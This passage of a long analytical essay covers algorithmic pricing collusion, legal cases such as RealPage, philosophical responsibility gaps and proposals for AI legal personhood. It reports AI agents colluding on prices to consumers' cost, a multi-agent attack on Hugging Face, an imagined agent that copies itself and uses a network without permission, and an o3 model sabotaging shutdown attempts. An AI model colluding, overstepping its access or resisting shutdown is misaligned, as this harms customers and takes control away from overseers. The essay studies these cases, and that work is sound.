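In the 2020 draft, Assad and the same colleagues found that in areas with just two competing stations, profit margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be an increase of about 2 cents. Later drafts revised the figures, but Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) again found that margins rose only if both stations adopted it. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase.

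If the software were simply a better tool, for example because it predicted demand more accurately, a station should have gained from it even when its competitor did not use it, and so should a station with no competitor. The increase seems to come from the two programs' effect on each other, which would make it a rare example of a group effect in a real market.

The study cannot show how the effect arose, because the researchers inferred who had adopted the software and could not see what the programs were doing. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations, or the stations may have bought their software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, discusses the concern that a software supplier could act as a hub through which its customers collude.

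### Language models need no training period

A language model can set prices from the first day, so the objection about speed does not apply. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its main instruction was to maximise the user's long-run profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions included nothing about cooperating or avoiding price wars.

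Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. In one, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Few shopkeepers would expect such a small change in wording to affect their customers.

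The agents' notes help explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes from early rounds with a sentence about avoiding a price war, then reran those rounds. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. An agent's stated reasons can be unreliable, but this experiment showed that the notes affected the price.

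However, the agents punished price cuts only mildly. When one agent cut its price by $1, the other cut its own by about 10 cents in the next round under the profit-focused instructions, and by about 2 cents under the other instructions. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more. High prices may therefore be less stable between language models than between Calvano's programs, because a seller whose agent cuts prices more readily can earn more.

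### What newer studies add

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The agents earned about 43% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4 and still overcharged, though it earned less from doing so. In a 2025 study with other colleagues, Fish found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

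Other research suggests risks beyond high prices. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market, each specialising in different goods, without communicating directly. It also cites Affonso (2026), in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents. Consumers lost out even though the platform and the sellers were not competitors.

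Agents that can communicate may collude more openly. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models used the available communication channels to collude. Andon Labs is a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses.

Researchers disagree about what to call collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Fish and colleagues use it for any high prices that learning programs reach without anyone designing them to. The broader definition covers more of the harm, since customers pay the same whether or not the programs retaliate, but it also covers mistakes that competition might correct without regulators intervening.

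The simulations also leave out much of what happens in real markets, where sellers face new competitors, changing costs and customers who shop around, and where a manager may override the program. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one length of time. The case therefore depends on the German study, but that study covers only petrol in one country, and petrol prices are unusually easy to compare.

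### Competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The owners of the two petrol stations commit a crime if they agree over the phone to charge the high price, but not if each just watches the other's sign and decides not to start a price war, even though drivers pay just as much.

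Two programs that reach high prices separately look more like the station owners who watch each other's signs. Competition policy usually targets only explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues note. This gap differs from the one in hacking law, where prosecutors struggle to find a person who intended the break-in. A station owner may fully intend to charge a high price, and that is legal. Proving that the owner was careless about the software would not prove an agreement either.

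The gap is also much older than AI. In 1984 an appeals court overturned an FTC order against the pricing practices of companies that made a petrol additive. The companies had adopted the practices independently, without any agreement, and the court also found too little evidence that the practices had significantly reduced competition. Courts have good reason to be cautious, because a judge who can order competitors to stop talking to each other can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices.

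A rule that used to miss a few cases may miss many if software can keep prices high in markets where people could not. In older laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly when there were two sellers, but rarely with three and almost never with four. Calvano's programs still colluded with four, although some newer experiments have found people colluding equally well.

An honest business would also find it hard to notice that its pricing software was keeping prices high. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it will collude and is clearly told no, as they were when they asked ChatGPT. Several such merchants could overcharge their customers while acting in good faith. Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, had little sympathy for companies that don't understand their pricing software. "'The model did it' is not compliance,"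 he said in May 2026. But having a poor compliance programme is not in itself an agreement to fix prices.

### When rivals share one program

The biggest lawsuits so far concern competitors that used the same software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about leases and occupancy, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. It also alleges that some features tended to push rents up and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage ran. The government argued that the landlords had agreed to share the data and to use software they knew would align their prices.

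In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing. Its software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. Private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will check on the company for three years. RealPage's lawyer defended its past use of anonymised data and said the settlement confirmed that its product changes were legal, according to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*.

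RealPage has to follow these terms while it waits for the court to make them final. The court had apparently not done so by July 2026, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge still referred to that step as in the future. The judge had already approved a settlement with another landlord, Greystar, in March, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). In June, LivCor, also a landlord, settled with nine states for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

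Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states are resisting RealPage's argument that the federal settlement ends their case. A separate lawsuit by the District of Columbia was due to go to trial in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Because so many defendants have settled, these cases have produced a lot of money and new restrictions but no verdict on whether using the software was price-fixing.

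In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests in Las Vegas sued over Cendyn's software, which recommended room rates to several competing hotels. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that the hotels' separate licences for the same software did not restrain competition between them. The result depended on the details of the case, including that the hotels remained free to ignore the recommendations and that the guests did not claim the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another. By the time of the appeal, the guests had also dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, so the court did not rule on it.

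| How competitors set prices | Example | Where a court could look for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One program that pools their private data | RealPage, as alleged | Contracts, shared data and meetings |
| One program that does not pool private data | The Las Vegas hotels | Separate licences, which were not enough |
| Separate programs | The experiments by Calvano and by Fish | Only the prices themselves |

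RealPage is therefore a poor example of harm without human direction. If the allegations are true, people designed the features, handed over the data and attended the meetings. In a separate article on policy, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues likewise argue that some algorithms help sellers collude without raising any new legal issue. The difficult cases are in the last row of the table.

Two competitors could also use the same general-purpose model without sharing any data. Their agents might respond to each other in similar ways, but the model's supplier would not be coordinating them as RealPage allegedly did. A court would probably treat this more like competitors using separate programs than like the RealPage case.

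### California and New York

Two states have changed their laws to make cases about shared software easier to bring. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. To start a case, claimants no longer have to describe facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the defendants, but they still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion to win.

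New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to rented homes. It targets software that gathers data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow such recommendations can break the law even without proof that they spoke to each other, so the law effectively treats using the software as collusion. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it violates freedom of speech.

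Neither law does much about the two petrol stations if each has its own program that uses only the price on the other's sign. California's law still requires an agreement or coercion, and New York's applies only to software that gathers data from several landlords. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with cases where an identifiable company links the competitors.

### From prices to other harms

Pricing is simpler than most work companies might give to groups of agents. Every seller wants profit, and in a simulation researchers can calculate the competitive price and measure how far above it the programs settle. Measuring how far a team of agents had departed from good medical or legal advice would be much harder. The German study also had many similar stations to compare, whereas a group of agents assembled for one job may never work together again.

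People also had more control over these programs than "harm that nobody agreed to" might suggest. Each seller chose its software, gave it the goal of making money and kept the extra profit. That makes the companies much easier to find than those in the heating example, whose agents had chosen one another. In the experiments, nobody told the programs what strategy to use, but a person set the goal, and high prices served it well.

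The difficulty of finding the problem by checking one system at a time does seem likely to carry over. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 without a competitor, and it found the most profitable price, as a good pricing tool should. Similarly, a regulator inspecting a German station would have found no increase in its margins if it was the only one in its area to have adopted the software. Margins rose when a nearby competitor adopted it too.

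## Can there be harm for which nobody is responsible?

Suppose the pricing programs at two petrol stations separately learn to avoid price wars, and drivers overpay for a year. Each owner wanted to make money, as shop owners normally do, and neither knew what the software had learned. It is hard to say whom the drivers should blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where blame for a harm seems appropriate but no person fairly deserves it.

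### Blame without control

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues in three steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict or control what it does.
3. So some of the harm these machines cause has nobody to blame.

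With ordinary products, whoever had control over the cause of the harm is to blame. People know how candles behave, so someone whose candle burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. Nobody told the lift to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it either, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Errors are also unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error.

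Unlike the lift, many language models stop learning before customers use them. But an agent built on one still chooses its own steps in situations its developer never considered, so much of the argument applies to it too.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from "could not predict" to "had no control". The manufacturer could not predict where the lift would go, but could have programmed it never to leave anyone waiting for more than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He adds that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. This is persuasive for his example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, but less so for an agent that books flights.

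Matthias also accepts that blameless accidents are not new. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm while steering it by radio with a 20-minute delay, nobody is at fault and society shares the cost. He worries that such cases will become much more common.

### Many hands

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when no machine is involved. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. He argued for judging each official by what that person had caused and chosen, rather than blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group.

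In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. She identified three other barriers to accountability: developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022).

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, separate two meanings of "responsibility gap". In the first, whatever acted cannot be blamed because of the kind of thing it is, such as an animal or, usually, an AI system. Matthias's gap is of this kind, since it comes from the system's autonomy. In the second, the gap comes from how a group reaches its decisions, even if every member is a responsible adult. The problem of many hands belongs here, since it comes from the number of participants.

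Naumov and Tao count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it alone. Suppose a three-member committee votes unanimously for a harmful policy. No member could have stopped it, because the other two votes would have been enough, so nobody is responsible. But if a dean could have made the decision and passed it to the committee instead, the dean is responsible whatever the committee decides. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure guarantees that someone is responsible for the outcome only if it always gives someone the chance to settle the matter alone.

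A company that deploys a group of agents is in much the same position as the dean, because it could have left the work to people. By this test, OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face attack however many agents took part. But the test is too broad for deciding who deserves blame, since it also covers people who had no reason to expect harm.

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite mistake, in which blame falls on someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

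In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators had shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. Newspapers blamed human error, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

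Elish's more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver bore some blame, since investigators found that her phone had distracted her. But Uber had designed her job around watching a machine that nearly always worked, which people are bad at doing.

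Moral crumple zones come mainly from autonomy, because a machine takes over the work while a person remains nominally in charge. A large number of agent actions can make them worse. For example, an employee who has to approve 1,000 actions a day is an obvious person to blame when one goes wrong.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the philosophers' worry into mathematics. They model a group of people and AI agents that influence one another, and ask whether anyone could fairly divide responsibility for an outcome among them. Each member, human or AI, gets a share between 0 and 1. The shares have to meet four conditions:

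- **Attributability:** only members who helped cause the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability:** no member's share is larger than the probability that member could have given the outcome in advance, knowing their own action.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a set minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The model measures an agent's autonomy with two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy, X, is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy, E, is how much of what the agent believes is independent of what the supervisor believes. The agent's compound autonomy is A = X × E. For several agents, A is the lowest of their values.

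The theorem applies only if there is a loop of influence with at least one person and one AI agent in it. For example, a doctor acts on a program's advice, and the results affect what the program advises next. Let n be the number of members in the smallest such loop. According to the theorem, no division of responsibility can meet all four conditions if

A > 1 − 1/n

Tibebu and Shemtaga call the value on the right the Accountability Horizon.

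The simplest case is one person and one AI agent, so n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose X is 0.8 and E is 0.9, which makes A 0.72. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that neither member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A, or 0.28. Their shares of responsibility therefore total at most 0.56, which leaves at least 0.44 unassigned. Nobody else can take the remainder, because the proof concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect.

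The table shows what happens in larger loops if A stays at 0.72.

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Most responsibility the members can bear | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 × 0.28 = 1.12, more than enough | None |

In this model, adding members to the loop shrinks the gap, which is the reverse of the problem of many hands. The gap is largest when one person works with one agent. The theorem also doesn't apply to a loop that contains only AI agents, or to a chain that passes work in one direction, as the heating example might. So even if the theorem is right, it is about autonomy and doesn't support the idea that groups of agents need separate rules.

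Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency and audits cannot close the gap while autonomy stays the same. But if better monitoring let the supervisor see more of what the agent believed, E might fall from 0.9 to 0.6, bringing A to 0.48, below the threshold for two members. They count this as reducing the agent's autonomy, although the agent could still do everything it did before.

All the examples in the paper are invented. One is a trading firm with ten people and eight agents. Its A is 0.621 and the threshold is 0.667, so a small increase in autonomy would create a gap. The researchers also generated 3,000 random groups, but they acknowledge that this tested only whether the model was internally consistent, not whether it described real systems.

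### Which condition should go?

A critic would probably drop the foreseeability condition first. Under it, a drunk driver who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on the way home, and did, could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility. Courts usually ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether it was likely. The example involves no AI, so the condition produces responsibility gaps almost everywhere, not just above a threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that, below the threshold, the contributors' foresight adds up to at least 1.

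The proof's limit on foresight is also doubtful. An agent's actions can be very hard to predict even when the harm they will cause is not. Suppose an agent picks one of ten routes at random, and nine of them lead to a crash. Its supervisor can't predict the route, but can foresee a 90% chance of a crash. Such cases are a serious problem for the proof, because it relies on autonomy making outcomes hard to foresee.

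Completeness is open to a different objection. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, write that "responsibility is not a pie", so one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. Two burglars who carry off a safe together are each guilty of the whole burglary. Similarly, under joint and several liability, each company owes the victim the whole loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their result no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

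The paper presents the theorem as a limit on legal, ethical and regulatory accountability, but the four conditions don't all belong to the same kind of responsibility. Blame may depend on foresight, but people's shares of it don't have to add up to 100%. When lightning burns down a barn, for example, nobody is to blame. Shares of compensation do have to add up to 100%, because someone has to bear the whole cost of a $100,000 repair. But compensation need not depend on foresight, since strict liability requires neither foresight nor control.

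A critic can therefore reject the completeness assumption when assigning blame and the foreseeability assumption when deciding compensation. The result has more force where victims must prove negligence to be compensated, because their compensation then depends on what someone could have foreseen.

### Philosophers who deny the gap

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, not a shortage. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap "a mirage". On its account, designers are responsible for how they build a system, deployers for where they use it and operators for checking what it does. Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs have also argued against treating such gaps as a serious new problem. Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace the dispute to old disagreements about what responsibility is, which they think matter more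 than any feature of the technology.

The simplest reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for deploying something they can't predict. Someone who keeps a tiger doesn't know what it will do on a particular afternoon, but they know it is dangerous. Burgess (2026) wrote in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, after the summer's break-ins, that an agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Burgess also thinks it may be impossible to trace a particular decision to any human. The two claims are consistent if the owner is responsible for running the agent rather than for making its decisions.

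This reply works well when the danger was known, as it was at OpenAI by 27 June, but less well when a careful deployer had no reason to expect that kind of harm. Blaming that deployer would be unfair, though Baum and colleagues argue the deployer would still owe an explanation.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a professor whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. The professor has given it careful instructions and checks its work regularly, but the agent exposes a colleague's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues think the professor must answer to the colleague even if the professor was not at fault. They call this strict moral answerability. If the professor can justify or excuse what happened, no blame follows.

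The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. If the professor's instructions were faultless, the professor has nothing to reconsider. Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. That seems right, but it may not help the colleague much, because the professor's honest answer might be "I took every precaution I could think of."

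People can also agree in advance to answer for harm. Kiener's *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) discusses a proposal that military commanders should accept blame and punishment beforehand for any harm their autonomous weapons cause. Kiener prefers a milder version, in which people make themselves answerable for an AI system's harm before or after it happens. A company could do this by naming a responsible manager before it launches an agent. But if that manager had no power to change or stop the agent, they would be a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for harm they could not control.

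Baum and colleagues deliberately leave out groups of agents that negotiate with one another and serve several people. In the heating example, each company could explain what its own agent had done, but none had the job of explaining why the agents' combined actions flooded a house. Involving several agents and companies makes a full explanation harder to get, even if it does not change who deserves blame.

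According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), John Danaher argues that a gap in responsibility can be welcome when it spares people the burden of a tragic choice. A hospital might let software decide which of two dying patients gets the last ventilator, so that no doctor has to live with the decision. The argument is reasonable when every option is terrible, but few business decisions are like that.

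### What compensation leaves undone

Strict liability can pay for a loss that was nobody's fault. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that looking only at who must compensate leaves out other valuable parts of responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, whose work *AUDITA* (2026) summarises, divide the responsibility gap into four:

- **culpability:** someone deserves blame
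- **moral accountability:** people can explain their own part in what happened
- **public accountability:** officials can explain their decisions to the public
- **active responsibility:** people know what they must do to prevent harm, and do it

A cheque does not provide any of these, although the prospect of having to write one may encourage a company to prevent harm.

Victims often want an explanation as well as money. The renters who sued RealPage got money but no verdict. *AUDITA* proposes that multi-agent systems keep records that let investigators work out what caused a particular harm, rather than only check whether the system is well run in general. Such records would be useful even if nobody was at fault.

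Preventing a harm from happening again depends on explaining how it happened. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission put much of the blame on the operators, but it also recommended paying more attention to how people and control-room equipment work together. Replacing the operators would have left the next shift with the same misleading instruments. Airline crash investigators are similarly supposed to find out how to prevent future crashes, not to apportion blame.

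Whoever pays for the harm may also be unable to fix the problem. For example, a deployer's insurer may compensate a victim when only the developer can retrain the model. If several companies are involved, they may have to act together to fix it. In the heating example, the orchestrating agent has to pass on the warning about frozen pipes, and the scheduling agent has to take it into account. A court order to pay the neighbour would not ensure that either happened.

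It is harder to judge how well compensation deters harm. Having to pay victims gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but a company may find it cheaper to pay every victim than to keep an approval step. That may be acceptable when the losses are wrong tickets, but not when they are deaths or leaked medical records, which money cannot put right. Compensation also deters very little if victims don't sue or never notice the harm.

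All these remedies depend on finding a person or company. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent that has no identifiable owner, or that keeps running long after its owner is gone. Somebody presumably started it and may well have been responsible for what it later did. But if that person is dead or untraceable, nobody is left to pay the victims, explain what happened or switch the agent off.

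## Could an agent, or a group of agents, be held responsible itself?

If nobody can find an agent's owner, a court might try to hold the agent itself responsible. The law already does this with some things that are not people. A company can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits, though it has no body or mind. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note in *The Rights Monster* that historians usually trace the idea to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in about 1250 that a monastery could have certain rights even though it had no soul.

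Hoel and Aguirre distinguish two kinds of legal person. Natural persons are human beings, whose rights nobody may take away. Juristic persons, such as companies, have some of the same rights because this is convenient for everyone else. Proposals to make AI agents liable mostly involve juristic personhood, so they don't depend on whether AI is conscious.

### When a group has its own views

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right, with its own aims and judgements.

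In an October 2026 interview, published as *Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman 2026), List gave three conditions for being an agent. An agent must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A company can meet all three conditions through its reports, plans and staff, but a crowd flowing through a public square can't, even if it moves in patterns that nobody planned.

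A group's judgements can't always be a tally of its members' judgements, because majority votes on linked questions can contradict each other. Suppose three managers look after an empty building. They agree to turn on the heating if a frost is coming and the pipes contain water, and to leave it off otherwise. They then vote on each question.

| | Is a frost coming? | Do the pipes contain water? | Should we turn on the heating? |
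|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Manager B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Manager C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority is not. It accepts both reasons for heating the building and then votes to leave it cold.

The managers could avoid this by voting only on the frost and the pipes, and using the results to decide whether to turn on the heating. The heating would then go on, although two of the three managers think it should stay off. They could instead vote only on the heating and leave it off, but they could not justify that decision, because most of them think a frost is coming and most think the pipes contain water. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can guarantee consistent answers to linked questions if it counts every member equally and decides every question by the same rule.

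This makes it harder to reduce a group's responsibility to that of its members. If the heating goes on and starts a fire, B and C can truthfully say that they thought it should be off, and A had only one vote. List and Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can form a judgement about it, and controls what it does. The members may also be responsible for their own parts.

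### Are groups of AI agents like companies?

List told Franklin and Rachman that groups such as companies and churches were arguably the first artificial agents, so the law on companies could be a template for AI. A court can hold a company liable even when no employee, manager or board member is individually liable, which helps to fill gaps in responsibility. List thinks that when no person's conduct explains a harm that AI caused, society must either treat it like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find a way to assign responsibility. A court can penalise a company by taking its assets, but it is less clear what it could take from an AI system.

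List also discussed how groups can perform better than their members. In the 1990s the political scientist Nicholas Miller used students' answers to multiple-choice exams to create an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This "aggregate student" did much better than the real students on average. If three students each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of one another, for example, the majority is right about 78% of the time.

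The aggregate student is not an agent by List's three conditions, because it has no goals and can't do anything. So a group of AI agents is not responsible for an outcome just because it achieved something no member could have achieved alone.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face have a better claim to be a group agent, since they pooled what they knew, divided up the work and were trying to pass the same test. But they had no way to make a decision that bound the whole group. Agents could refuse to take part or veto another agent's plan, but the others could ignore them. A company's board, by contrast, can forbid something and dismiss anyone who does it anyway. So it seems more accurate to say that about 700 agents joined the attack than that the group decided on it.

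In a 2021 paper on group agency and AI, List suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their designers have made them function as moral agents or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. The second condition is much easier to check, because a regulator can read an insurance policy but would struggle to establish that a system reliably acts on moral reasons.

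### A penalty needs a lasting target

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, think the law will have to penalise AI agents directly. In *How to Count AIs*, they imagine someone who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheaper agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

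Arbel and colleagues say the law needs to identify AI agents in two ways. Thin identity connects an agent's action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks have to connect accounts to customers, so that a victim can sue the agent's owner. Thick identity sorts AI agents into distinct, lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, which courts need if they want to deter the agents themselves.

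They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if the twins are equally happy when either of them succeeds, Anna may confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

Copies of an AI agent raise the same problem, and it is hard to tell which kind of twins they resemble. An agent can also merge with others, change its model partway through a task, or exist for only a few minutes. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged attempts to shut it down. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that this was their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend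 their concern for themselves to their copies. One sentence in a prompt is weak evidence for this, since it may have affected the models in other ways.

An agent with no future can be hard to deter. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents sacrificed their own tasks for the group when their budgets were nearly gone, and a penalty could have taken almost nothing away from them.

### Why not just make people liable?

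Some owners are dead, abroad or unable to pay, but Arbel and colleagues think human liability would be insufficient even if every owner were solvent and easy to find. Liability deters people from harm they can prevent, but even a careful owner often can't predict what an agent will do. Watching every step would take so much effort that there would be little point in using the agent.

They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart should be liable if it encouraged the killings or could easily have prevented them. But it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee knew about the plan and could easily have chosen not to carry it out.

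An AI developer can retrain a model and test it repeatedly, whereas Walmart can't rebuild an employee's character or test 10,000 copies of that employee before opening a shop. Liability for the developer can therefore change how an agent behaves, even if the agent knows nothing about the law. Strict liability would also discourage companies from using agents for jobs where the expected harm exceeds the benefit, however careful the companies are. Arbel and colleagues are right that such liability leaves some harm undeterred, but less than their Walmart example suggests.

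### A company for AI agents to run

The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each official act would carry a digital certificate, and the law would treat anything done with that certificate as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that an agent had exceeded its authority.

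Thin identity would come from a public register of owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge because agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals. If a court takes $50,000 from an A-corp, all the agents that depend on its assets have less to work with, however many copies there are. The agents in charge would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that have similar goals. A-corps that chose those agents badly would waste their money and close.

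That last step is optimistic because an A-corp that makes money from harm nobody detects will grow, even though wasteful ones will fail. An A-corp might also cause a catastrophe before it runs out of money, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) presents two approaches as an open question for economists. The first is to register every agent that makes contracts or other transactions to a person or organisation that is accountable for everything the agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would similarly tie each agent to a legal person whose identity a registrar holds. The second approach is to give agents legal personhood and their own assets, which a court could seize.

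Registration makes it easier to find someone to sue, but Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor avoid. Even strict product liability has exceptions for some unforeseeable causes. Agency law limits a principal's liability, but those limits are also hard to apply when the instruction is "go make $1 million". Lawmakers would probably have to write new liability rules as well as create a register.

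Giving agents assets removes the need to prove that a human was at fault, but somebody has to provide the money, and the agent has to meaningfully control it. Hadfield and Koh expect this to affect how developers design agents and how efficiently agents can do business. A-corps would combine the two approaches, with a registered human owner and a separate fund that courts could seize.

### Could the owner hide behind the agent?

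The most serious objection to giving an AI agent its own legal identity is that it could let the people who profit from the agent avoid liability. Air Canada lost the chatbot case partly because the tribunal would not treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity. If the chatbot had been a separate entity with C$100 in assets, the customer might have won about C$812 but collected only C$100.

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than their investment. Suppose a shortcut would earn an A-corp $2,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000, so the A-corp should not take the shortcut. But if it has only $10,000 in assets, it can lose no more than that in a lawsuit, and its expected loss is $100. The shortcut is then profitable for the A-corp and its owner, while the victim bears nearly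 all the risk. Even if the victim were certain to win in court, the shortcut would be profitable unless the A-corp had at least $200,000 in assets.

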